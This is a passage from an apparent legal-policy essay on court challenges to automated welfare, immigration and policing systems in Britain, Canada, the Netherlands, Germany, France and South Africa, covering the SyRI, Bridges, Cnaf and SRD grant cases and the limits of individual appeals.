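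The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and agencies will probably argue that the definition also takes effect only in December 2027.

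### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after Brexit but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Article 22 generally barred organisations from letting software make significant decisions alone, but the new articles allow it if organisations provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions apply when the decision uses sensitive data.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B contains the restrictions on sensitive data. Article 22C requires that people receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

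The definition is an improvement because it puts into the statute what used to be only guidance. Nora could argue that an official who never saw her pay dates was not meaningfully involved. If she won that point, the agency would have to tell her about the automation and let her respond.

But the rules also give agencies a reason to add a reviewer, because the Article 22C safeguards no longer apply once human involvement is meaningful. And because British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, a judge might look only at the official's final decision and not ask whether the score had already determined it. Article 22D poses a further risk, because ministers run many of the systems in question and could use their power under it to declare a fairly thin form of review sufficient.

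### The *Tameside* duty and decision support

A claimant who can't use Article 22C can still rely on ordinary public law. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest the claimant could argue that an official who followed a prompt without thinking failed to exercise her discretion, ignored relevant facts, or failed to make proper enquiries. The duty to make proper enquiries is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside.

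A newly elected council in Tameside had decided to keep its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He lost in the House of Lords, where Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

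Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to software. The authority should make reasonable enquiries into the facts of the case and, if a system materially influences the decision, into whether that system is suitable and reliable. The authority needs to know more about the system the more an official relies on it.

The difficulty is that courts usually let a public authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of the textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this standard is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where the system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already deal with such cases, because what an authority needs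 to know depends on the circumstances. If it relies heavily on a system's recommendation, it may need evidence that the system is reliable in order to decide rationally.

The two approaches would often lead to the same result. An agency that never tested a tool it relied on heavily should lose under either. They differ when the agency made only a small effort to check the tool, such as reading the supplier's brochure and trying the tool on 50 old cases. A judge applying the ordinary standard could easily conclude that a reasonable authority might have stopped there. Under Craig's approach, the judge would ask whether 50 cases were enough to reveal errors affecting a small group of claimants. Craig has the better argument for decisions about benefits or asylum, because weak testing is likely to be more common than none. But stricter review would require more technical evidence, which courts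 are badly equipped to hear in judicial review.

The Home Office's asylum summaries would be a good test, since more than a fifth of the few that experts checked had failed. Because caseworkers are supposed to read the full evidence as well, a claimant would need to show that her caseworker had relied on the summary, perhaps by pointing to a mistake in it that the refusal repeated. She could then argue that no reasonable department would let officials rely on summaries with that failure rate without checking many more.

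### Chinook and generative AI

Canadian federal law has no equivalent of Article 22, and the federal courts have shown little interest in how officials use software. The immigration department's Chinook tool copies data from applicants' files into a spreadsheet, lets officers process many applications at once and offers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook doesn't make decisions.

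In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the use of Chinook software made the decision unfair and unreasonable. The Federal Court dismissed his case. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but found that an officer had made the decision. He considered the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant because a court reviews whether the decision was fair and reasonable on the record.

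That approach spares the court an inquiry into the software, and an applicant can still win if the reasons ignore her evidence. But it assumes the record shows what the officer thought. If the officer picked a paragraph from a menu after seeing one row of a spreadsheet, the reasons may look adequate even though nobody weighed the application. To tell, the judge would need to know how long the officer spent on the file and what the officer saw on the screen, the kind of evidence Uber failed to produce.

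Generative AI makes the record even less reliable, because it can write reasons that look original in each case. In 2024 the information regulator in the Australian state of Victoria reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court. The report contained inaccurate personal information and described evidence of a risk to the child as a strength of the parents' care. The regulator found that the errors had not changed the outcome of the case, but ordered the worker's department to block its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

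In Britain, Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, suspected that officials at HMRC, the tax authority, were using generative AI to write letters about tax relief for research. He made a freedom of information request in 2023. HMRC first refused to release the information, then would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. In August 2025 a tribunal ordered it to say whether it held the information. By then the proceedings had taken more than a year and a half, much longer than a taxpayer has to appeal against a decision.

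## Weighing privacy and discrimination: SyRI and later risk-scoring cases

A claimant can also challenge the law behind an automated system, regardless of who made the decision, by arguing that the law interferes too much with a fundamental right. In Europe the usual basis is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) applied this test to SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, and ruled against the state without seeing how the system worked.

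### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Officials had been linking files for such purposes for years before Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis in 2014. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

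The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including data on work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines, permits and civic integration duties. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

A project started when two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to use SyRI. It then went through these steps:

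1. The bodies sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities.
2. The agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files and ran them against a risk model.
3. The model gave points for each warning sign it found, with more points for the less probable ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off.
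4. The agency decoded the flagged records and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who chose the cases worth investigating.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people to the bodies in the project.

The government gave a few examples of warning signs, including a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year and a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles within a short time. Neither proves fraud, and officials could not penalise anyone based on a risk report alone. But the report stayed in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

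Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The minister announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them. If SyRI had flagged Nora, she would have found out only by reading the gazette, realising that a project affected her neighbourhood and making a request, unless an investigator contacted her first.

### The judgment

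Several human rights and privacy groups sued in 2018, together with an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council representing benefit claimants, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The FNV trade union federation joined them. The court rejected the two writers as plaintiffs because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, and the benefit claimants' council because it had no legal personality. The other four organisations could continue.

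The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning. The state replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The state refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators or the data used in any project, because people might adjust their behaviour. The judges wrote that they could not tell whether the state's description was correct. They assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but found that the legislation allowed it.

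Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the first dispute was over how serious the interference was. The judges considered the amount of data, the secrecy and the lack of notice. They also found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person even if no investigation followed. They left open whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to count as a basis in law, because they had decided that it failed the later test of necessity.

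The court accepted the state's aim of combating fraud. The state estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They argued that the SyRI projects had achieved little and that stricter checks on new applications would work better. The court ruled that the claimants had not supplied enough facts about this alternative and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

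That was generous to the state. Participating bodies had to tell the minister what came of each risk report, so the government should have had figures on how often SyRI found fraud. If it hardly ever did, even a small intrusion would be hard to justify.

The state lost on fair balance, where the judges used three principles from EU data protection law to interpret Article 8.

The first was transparency. The legislation did not show which facts could justify suspicion, what kind of algorithm SyRI used or how the inspectorate had validated it. Without this information, people could not defend themselves against a risk report or, if they were never flagged, check that officials had used their data properly. The judges also connected secrecy with discrimination. The state had confirmed that it used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the claimants argued that this would uncover more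 irregularities there and so confirm the districts' reputation. The judges did not consider this targeting unlawful in itself, but they saw a risk of SyRI linking people to fraud because of low socio-economic status or an immigration background, and they could not check whether anyone had dealt with that risk.

The state pointed out that human analysts removed false positives. The court considered that insufficient because how the analysts made their selection was also secret.

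The other two principles were purpose limitation, which means using data only for specified purposes, and data minimisation, which means using no more data than those purposes require. The judges accepted that the statute defined its purposes specifically enough. But they objected that each body checked only whether its own files were necessary, and that nobody independent reviewed the combined data before the minister approved its use. A municipality might reasonably decide to contribute housing records, and the tax authority income records, without either considering what the two would reveal when joined with 15 other kinds of data. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

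The state had assessed the effects on privacy when it drafted the legislation, before the GDPR applied, and argued that it did not have to repeat the assessment for every project. The court was unconvinced, particularly because it knew of only five projects since the legislation took effect.

### Ruling on a model nobody would show

The court held that the SyRI rules had no binding effect on the four organisations or the people whose interests they represent. It did not need to understand the model to decide this, because it was reviewing the legislation. It could read the legislation to see whether anyone outside the government could check the model or, failing that, whether other safeguards made up for the secrecy. Withholding the model could not help the state, because the less the judges knew about it, the more the legislation needed independent checks, which it lacked.

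Canada's Supreme Court did something similar in *Ewert*, when it held the prison service responsible for failing to do research. Both courts treated a gap in the evidence as a failure by the government. However, a court using this method could stop a fair and accurate system because the legislation behind it was poor. That risk seems acceptable when the state has deliberately withheld the evidence, as the judges in SyRI said it had.

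The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court found a risk of discrimination that nobody could assess, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also did not decide whether SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR. The claimants had argued that a risk report was an automated decision without meaningful human involvement. The court's finding of a significant effect supports part of that argument, but the judges considered it unnecessary to decide the rest. They accepted that agencies may use risk profiles in principle, and distinguished earlier Dutch rulings that had allowed officials to compare limited sets of data using objective criteria.

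The claimants also failed to get the models used in two projects, so people whom SyRI had flagged did not learn why. The Hague District Court said that the claimants could seek the models through the administrative courts, and that the legislation's unlawfulness did not oblige the state to hand them over. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data because that claim was too general and depended on individual circumstances.

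### What replaced SyRI

The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. That ended SyRI, but it also meant no higher court considered the reasoning, so other Dutch courts are free to depart from it.

The court also held that Section 64 of the same statute, which lets public bodies exchange data to combat fraud, did not violate Article 8 when taken separately. An agency could therefore stop using SyRI and still do much of the same work. In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that officials had gone on combining data about residents of poor neighbourhoods in much the same way.

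Parliament was meanwhile considering a much broader data-sharing bill, which critics called "Super SyRI". The lower house passed it in December 2020, just as the childcare benefits scandal was showing how badly an agency could treat people it suspected of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject the bill, but the Senate approved it in 2024. It began to apply in 2025 as the Data Processing by Partnerships Act.

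The Act covers four kinds of partnership, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people with complex problems involving both care and safety. It authorises public bodies, and in some partnerships private ones, to pool data and analyse it automatically. It does not directly replace SyRI, since routine benefit checks are not its main concern. It has several safeguards that the SyRI legislation lacked, including privacy audits and committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful. But the committees can only advise, and the court had raised the same objection to SyRI's steering group. Whether the Act would pass the test the court applied in 2020 depends heavily on how much the partnerships publish about their methods and whether the auditors are independent enough to find fault.

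### *Bridges*: police who had not checked for bias

The Court of Appeal in London examined similar questions six months after the SyRI ruling, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had been scanning faces in public places and comparing them with watchlists of several hundred people. If the software found a possible match, an officer looked at both pictures before anyone intervened. The software deleted the other faces almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had probably scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and again at a protest outside an arms fair.

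Bridges won under Article 8 because the rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The British judges therefore decided the case on the requirement of a proper basis in law, which the Dutch court had skipped. They agreed with the police on proportionality. They thought the effect on Bridges was very slight, and that scanning many other people too did not make it weightier.

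A fraud model may intrude only trivially on each person's privacy while giving the government detailed knowledge of a whole population. Challenges to such mass systems are therefore harder to win when a court weighs only the effect on one person, because it will rarely find that intrusion disproportionate. The Hague judges considered the legislation's effect on everyone whose data SyRI might use, probably because organisations had brought the claim.

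Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal held that the police had broken this duty by never testing the software for bias, either themselves or through someone independent. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges's expert witness could not test it without the manufacturer's secret training data. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy the duty, because people can also misidentify faces.

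The court issued a declaration but did not ban the technology. South Wales Police wrote new policies on watchlists and locations and, with the Metropolitan Police, commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings police used. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched black people more often. This gives police a specific reason not to lower the threshold, and a later claimant could check whether they had.

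Testing does not guarantee that police will act on the results. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of a different program, which police use to search their national database for a suspect's face. At one setting it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold for a match to reduce the disparity, then reversed the change after forces complained about fewer leads. The equality duty may allow this, because it requires a public body to consider discrimination properly, not to achieve a particular result. A claimant with figures like these would do better to argue that the searches themselves are discriminatory.

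The same reasoning applies to benefits. According to Counsel, DWP already knows about the disparities by nationality in its advances model, so a court should ask what the department did about them.

### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave legislators the most detailed instructions. In February 2023 it ruled on police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg, after complaints organised by the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a litigation group. Hesse's police used hessenDATA, a system built on software from the American company Palantir, to search and connect previously separate databases. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it.

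The court started from the view that linking old data can be a new interference with privacy. When software connects a burglary victim's statement, a traffic stop and a telephone number, police may learn about relationships that none of the original officers knew of, even if each record is lawful and fairly harmless by itself. Police files also cover witnesses and victims, who have given no reason for suspicion.

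It then held that the more data police may use, and the more powerful the methods, the stronger the reasons for using them must be. If the law allows almost any data and any method, including self-learning systems, police may use the software only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there are concrete signs of a specific danger. If the legislature restricts the data and limits police to simple searches, it can allow the software in less serious situations. The legislature must make the main choices itself, not leave them to the police or the supplier.

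Both laws failed because they allowed very wide analysis for crime prevention even when there was not yet a sufficiently specific danger. The court declared Hamburg's provision void, but let Hesse keep using its own under restrictions until the end of September 2023 to give the state time to amend it.

As in The Hague, the judges could rule without inspecting the software because they considered what the law permitted police to do with it. It made no difference whether Palantir's program was well designed or whether Hesse's police had so far used it cautiously. The German method makes it harder for a legislature to satisfy the court with procedure alone. An audit or a published explanation would not have saved Hesse's law if it still allowed the same data, methods and low threshold.

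Hesse passed a narrower provision in 2023 and kept the software. Bavaria adopted a law for its own Palantir-based system in 2024, and GFF filed a constitutional complaint against that law in July 2025. Lawyers now measure each new statute against the 2023 ruling, but German police still use this kind of software.

### The French family benefits score

In the French case, the claimants can read the weights of the score they are challenging. France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, pays benefits through local offices. According to the application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, Cnaf has used algorithms since the 2010s to help those offices choose which recipients to check. La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the challenge, says the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month.

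Fifteen organisations brought case no. 498440 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. They had asked Cnaf's director to withdraw the decision to use the algorithm. He did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal that can be challenged in court. Ten more groups joined the case in January 2026. The organisations object to the scale of the data processing, rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and argue that the score discriminates.

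#### The variables and the code

The score estimates the risk that a household has received a large overpayment. La Quadrature du Net lists low income, unemployment, and receipt of the minimum income or disability benefits among the factors that raise the score. Cnaf excludes some sensitive facts, including gender and nationality, according to its ethics committee's published minutes for October 2025.

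On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of a new version of its risk-scoring program, which it had begun using that month. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief for the original claimants, Cnaf filed a defence five days later that still argued for keeping the current version's code secret and did not mention the publication. The new version uses two years of data. One formula scores the months in which Cnaf calculated benefits from income data collected automatically each month, another scores the earlier months, and the program combines the two results.

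The code includes the weight, or coefficient, of each variable. Cnaf also lists each coefficient's exponential, the odds ratio, which is the factor by which the variable multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. If a household's probability is 10%, its odds are 1 to 9, and a characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A ratio above 1 moves a household up the list and one below 1 moves it down, so a lawyer can see which characteristics count against people without running the program.

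The disclosure does not cover the 2018 model that Cnaf was using in September 2024, the date of the refusal that the claimants are challenging. La Quadrature du Net asked for that model's code in late January 2026 and had received no answer when its lawyer wrote the brief. Replacing the model could also have let Cnaf argue that the dispute was out of date, as agencies elsewhere have done after changing a decision. French procedure reduces that risk. The claimants have asked the Conseil d'État, if it finds that the original decision was lawful, to consider whether the new model has since made it unlawful and, if so, to repeal it.

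#### The internal study

The claimants' most important evidence was a 2025 study by Cnaf's own statistics department. It compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024, under both the old and new models. Some of the claimant organisations sit on Cnaf's ethics committee, which received the study, and they gave it to the court. According to the brief, the groups over-represented in the top 5% under both models included recipients of the minimum income, housing benefit, in-work support, support for lone parents and the allowance for disabled children.

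Cnaf told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The claimants reply that it covered every recipient, so a misleading sample cannot explain the result. They are right about sampling, but the study's comparison uses the top 5% of scores, a group more than two and a half times as large as the one Cnaf checked. In 2021, Cnaf carried out 254,158 checks based on the score, equal to about 1.9% of 13.66 million households. The claimants think it very unlikely that the disparities disappear among the people actually checked, which is a reasonable inference. Cnaf could settle the point by publishing the same comparison for those people.

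Over-representation alone also doesn't show that the score is wrong. People with several means-tested benefits and changing incomes have more opportunities to be overpaid, so an accurate model would probably select them more often. To judge whether the difference is justified, the court would need to know how often checks on each group find nothing, and how much more money score-based checks recover than random ones would. The dispute over COMPAS showed that flags can be equally reliable for two groups and still fall much more often on innocent members of one of them.

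#### Cnaf's defence

Cnaf's arguments are known mainly from the parts quoted in its opponents' brief. On Article 22, Cnaf argues that calculating a score is not a decision. Inspectors choose which files to open and do not see the scores, and Cnaf says only a formal administrative act could count as a decision anyway.

The last argument is weak, because "decision" in the GDPR has its own meaning in EU law, and the CJEU held in SCHUFA that a score can count as one. The point about inspectors is not much stronger. They receive lists with the highest scores first and check the top 1% almost exhaustively, according to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting. That looks like the heavy reliance the CJEU described. Cnaf's best chance may be to argue that a check has no sufficiently serious effect, since it can end with no change to the person's benefits. But The Hague District Court considered the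 effect of a risk report alone serious enough, and a check affects the person more.

On discrimination, Cnaf accepts that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it says it selects households with no income less often. It adds that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would also affect some groups more than others. It defends using variables such as family situation by saying it needs those facts to calculate people's entitlements.

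The claimants answer that calculating a benefit and choosing whom to investigate are different uses of the same fact. This is persuasive, because an agency must know that a mother lives alone to pay her the right amount, but that doesn't explain why living alone should make an investigation more likely. The claimants treat the use of any protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 as direct discrimination. In their December 2025 reply, published by ANAS, an association of social workers, they also argue that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination based on sex. That claim is harder to support, since the score does not use sex and some single parents are men. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, fits the facts better because most single parents are women. French law also protects people who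 are vulnerable because of their economic situation, which makes the claim about low incomes stronger than it would be in many countries.

Cnaf has a sensible reason for looking for overpayments instead of all errors. It told its ethics committee that 90% of underpayments get corrected over time, compared with 40% of overpayments, so checks make more difference to overpayments. It also says that it uses its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits (Cnaf (2026)). Neither point shows whether random selection would work nearly as well. In the minutes of the November meeting, Cnaf recorded a reminder that the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean choosing people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. A court weighing proportionality should most want evidence comparing the two methods.

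#### Still no ruling

In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsperson, sent the Conseil d'État an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed serious discrimination. The claimants want the judges to refer the case to the CJEU so that a ruling would apply across the EU. They expected a hearing in spring 2026. No judgment or reference appears to have followed by early December, more than two years after they filed the case. Cnaf can keep using the score in the meantime.

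A win would not end targeted checks. According to Cnaf's note on the model, local offices also open checks when records conflict or an outside body reports someone. On 12 November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate challenge to one source of these reports, local anti-fraud committees through which police can ask a benefits office to investigate a person. It says police make several thousand such requests a year without having to justify them. It also says inspectors can obtain personal details from police files in return, even about victims. These checks don't require an algorithm, but a person checked this way may be even less likely to find out why than someone with a high score.

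### Whether a better-drafted law solves the problem

Judges already know how to review a legal framework, just as they know how to review a letter or a hearing. The government also cannot defeat a challenge to the framework by hiding the code, and a ruling can protect everyone the system might affect, including people who would never learn that it had flagged them.

The objection to these rulings is that a government can pass a better-drafted law and carry on. Hesse kept its Palantir software after amending its statute, South Wales Police resumed scanning faces, and the Dutch Parliament authorised new forms of data pooling. But the judges had mostly faulted the lack of limits and safeguards, so adding them was a proper response.

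Whether the second law is an improvement depends on what its safeguards require the government to do. If the Netherlands had revived SyRI with a published list of indicators and an independent body that tested the model before each project, the system would probably have satisfied the judges in The Hague on transparency. It might still have sent investigators disproportionately to immigrant families, but the claimants could have proved it with the indicators and test results, which they did not have in 2020. If Parliament had only added a committee that met in private and gave non-binding advice, the claimants would have been no better off.

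Courts can specify what evidence a new law must produce. *Bridges* led to published error rates because the judges required the police to check for bias. The Hague ruling was vaguer about what might compensate for secrecy, so it gave Parliament less guidance. The German court was strictest about data and thresholds, and such rules can limit harm even if nobody tests the software properly.

Reviewing the legal framework alone cannot settle the French dispute, because much of the kind of information the SyRI claimants lacked is now public. The Conseil d'État has the current model's weights and a study of whom it selects. It could still decide the case on Article 22 or the lack of a legal basis, but the French Parliament could then authorise the same score by statute. If the court rules on the discrimination claims, it will have to decide whether finding more overpayments justifies checking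 poorer families more often. Parliament could not so easily reverse that ruling, because EU equality law binds it too.

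## Handling mass errors with individual appeals

A successful challenge to a whole legal framework can protect everyone at once, but few people have the lawyers for one or can spend years on it. Most people who think a program got their case wrong can only appeal for themselves.

Suppose an agency's software decides 500,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 20% of them, or 100,000. If 2% of those claimants appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 1,600 errors and 98,400 remain. The agency could truthfully report that the tribunal overturned only 0.32% of its decisions, which would make the software seem far more accurate than it is.

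If 30% appeal instead, 30,000 cases reach a tribunal that can hear 10,000 a year. If the software keeps making the same mistakes, 60,000 people will be waiting after three years, and the last of them can expect to wait another six years. Even if the tribunal eventually heard every appeal from the first year, 76,000 of that year's errors would remain uncorrected.

The tribunal will also hear from people whom the software refused correctly. If 8,000 of them appeal, they and the 2,000 in the first example will use up the tribunal's capacity for the year, even though 98% of the people wrongly refused will not have appealed. The agency could correct all 100,000 errors by changing the program and running it again, and appeals can deal with mass errors only if they lead it to do so.

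### South Africa: appeals that repeat the check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults under 60 with very little income. Since April 2022, the rules have required online applications. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks each applicant against government records, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also asks the banks how much money reached the applicant's account that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624, wherever the money came from.

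In *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) surveyed poor adults who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. SASSA had attributed 71% of refusals to another source of income, but the researchers judged that only 24% of the people refused had enough money to be disqualified. One person's account had received payments for clothes their mother sewed for members of her church, and another person had received money from a sister to buy their mother's medication.

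The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that was suing the government over the grant, and they relied on what people told them about their income. They surveyed only people who had missed out on the grant, so their figures can't show how often the system makes mistakes overall. But the cause of the errors is hard to dispute, because a bank total doesn't show whether money came from a wage or a loan.

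An applicant refused by the South African Social Security Agency could appeal online to a tribunal, but the rules barred any evidence, such as payslips, that she had not given the agency when she applied. The tribunal ran the same checks the agency had already run.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants' barrister, Jason Brickhill, put the number of appeals at a million a month, with 99% refused. The government's figures are similar. Officials approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1%, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*. The same person can file many of these appeals, because applicants must appeal each month's refusal separately, as GroundUp's *What can I do if I appealed* explains. In the survey, 84% of applicants had appealed at least once and 5.3%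 had ever won.

Such a low success rate shows mainly that repeating the same check on the same data produces the same result, although it would normally suggest that the original decisions were right. New Zealand's benefit review committees wholly or partly changed about 17% of the decisions they dealt with in 2024–25, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's internal appeals process* (2025). The two countries' claimants and benefits differ too much for a strict comparison, but a reviewer who can consider new facts should sometimes reach a different decision.

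The system was overloaded with appeals, yet it also discouraged some people from appealing. John Mokoele, the official in charge of social assistance appeals, told The Citizen that most appellants now realise that "even appealing may not yield positive results", and attributed this to proper checks. Some people had reached the same conclusion and given up, including one who told Howson and colleagues that "the appeal doesn't change anything".

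### The High Court ruling

The think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants won in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa held that the system violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and struck down the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had already conceded was too restrictive. He also defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so a single loan or gift no longer counted.

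Twala did not need to examine any code. He recorded that both sides accepted that the government's databases were unreliable, and that SASSA itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument. Applicants had also described wrongful refusals in sworn statements, which the government had not answered.

The best-known error rate came from a 2021 report by university researchers and a team from the National Treasury, which later defended the system in court. The report suggested that the checks falsely rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, because the unemployment data were one to two years old. On appeal, Brickhill said that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. Both figures are rough. The 2021 estimate predates the rules that Twala reviewed, and it is a share of eligible people, while Brickhill's figure is a share of all applicants.

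SASSA could have estimated the share of wrong refusals much more accurately, at little cost, by investigating a random sample. If officials had investigated 500 refusals and found that 20% were wrong, the true rate would probably have been within four percentage points of that. SASSA would have learned more about the check's accuracy from those 500 investigations than from a million appeals that repeat the check.

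The weakest part of the ruling is the order striking down the database and bank checks altogether. The claimants had proposed a narrower order for the bank check, based on four faults, such as counting the same money twice when one household member passes it to another. SASSA would have had six months to report on how it would fix the faults, and would have had to ignore the bank results until the court was satisfied. That order would have protected applicants and let the government keep a way to check incomes. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), takes the case as a call for monitoring and says automated processes are not inherently unlawful. Twala's order goes further than requiring monitoring, which gives the government one of its better arguments on appeal.

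### The government's defence

GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025) reports that Twala gave the government permission to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness". An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

The government's lawyers first argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. They accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could have the records corrected and appeal. They also defended the checks as a protection against fraud, and pointed to self-help kiosks for people without a phone. Brickhill replied that only some offices had kiosks. The judges repeatedly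 asked why applicants who couldn't afford a phone should not get help at an office.

The argument about scale is persuasive for first decisions but much weaker for appeals. If officials spent 15 minutes on each of a million appeals a month, SASSA would need about 1,600 full-time staff. At an assumed R500,000 a year each, they would cost R800 million a year, or about 2% of what the grant pays out. SASSA would also receive fewer appeals if it asked people to explain a deposit before refusing them the grant.

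The second argument was cost. Roberts reports that Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, put the additional spending at R93 billion to R109 billion a year, while Damons gives a range of R93 billion to R139 billion. Either would be a huge increase on a grant that now costs about R38 billion. But Twala had also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit, and the estimates depend largely on how far it raises them. Courts are badly placed to set a welfare budget, and Marcus had good reason to complain if the judge had not properly assessed the Treasury's evidence.

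Cost is a poor reason for refusing people who qualify under the existing limit. The Treasury argued in the High Court that excluding loans and gifts from income could raise costs by as much as R60 billion a year, an estimate Judge Twala considered speculative. If it was even roughly right, the budget depended on wrongly counting large amounts of loans and gifts as income.

The appeal judges had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. The deputy minister for social development told Parliament that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment before the policy meant to replace the grant went any further.

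### The Dutch courts and childcare benefits

South African appeals failed because the tribunal didn't consider new facts. In the Netherlands, parents could take their cases to independent judges, but for eight years the country's highest general administrative court upheld the rule that was ruining them.

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to prove afterwards what they had paid for care. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, often demanded the whole year's benefit back if they could not account for the full cost. For example, a mother who received €12,000 towards childcare costing €15,000 might be able to prove that she paid all but €300. She would owe €240 if her benefit were reduced in proportion to the missing 2%, but under the office's "all-or-nothing" approach she would have to repay the full €12,000.

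Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the Council of State applied that approach from 2011 until October 2019. The judges thought the legislation required the strict result and gave them no power to soften it. Their argument had some basis, because the statute said that a parent owed the whole amount of a recovery. But the legislation did not clearly say that one missing payment cancelled the right to any benefit.

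*Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) recounts what the lower courts later found about their own judges. Most saw little room for a less strict approach, even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate. A small minority, mostly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the Council's line, but the Council could overturn their rulings on appeal.

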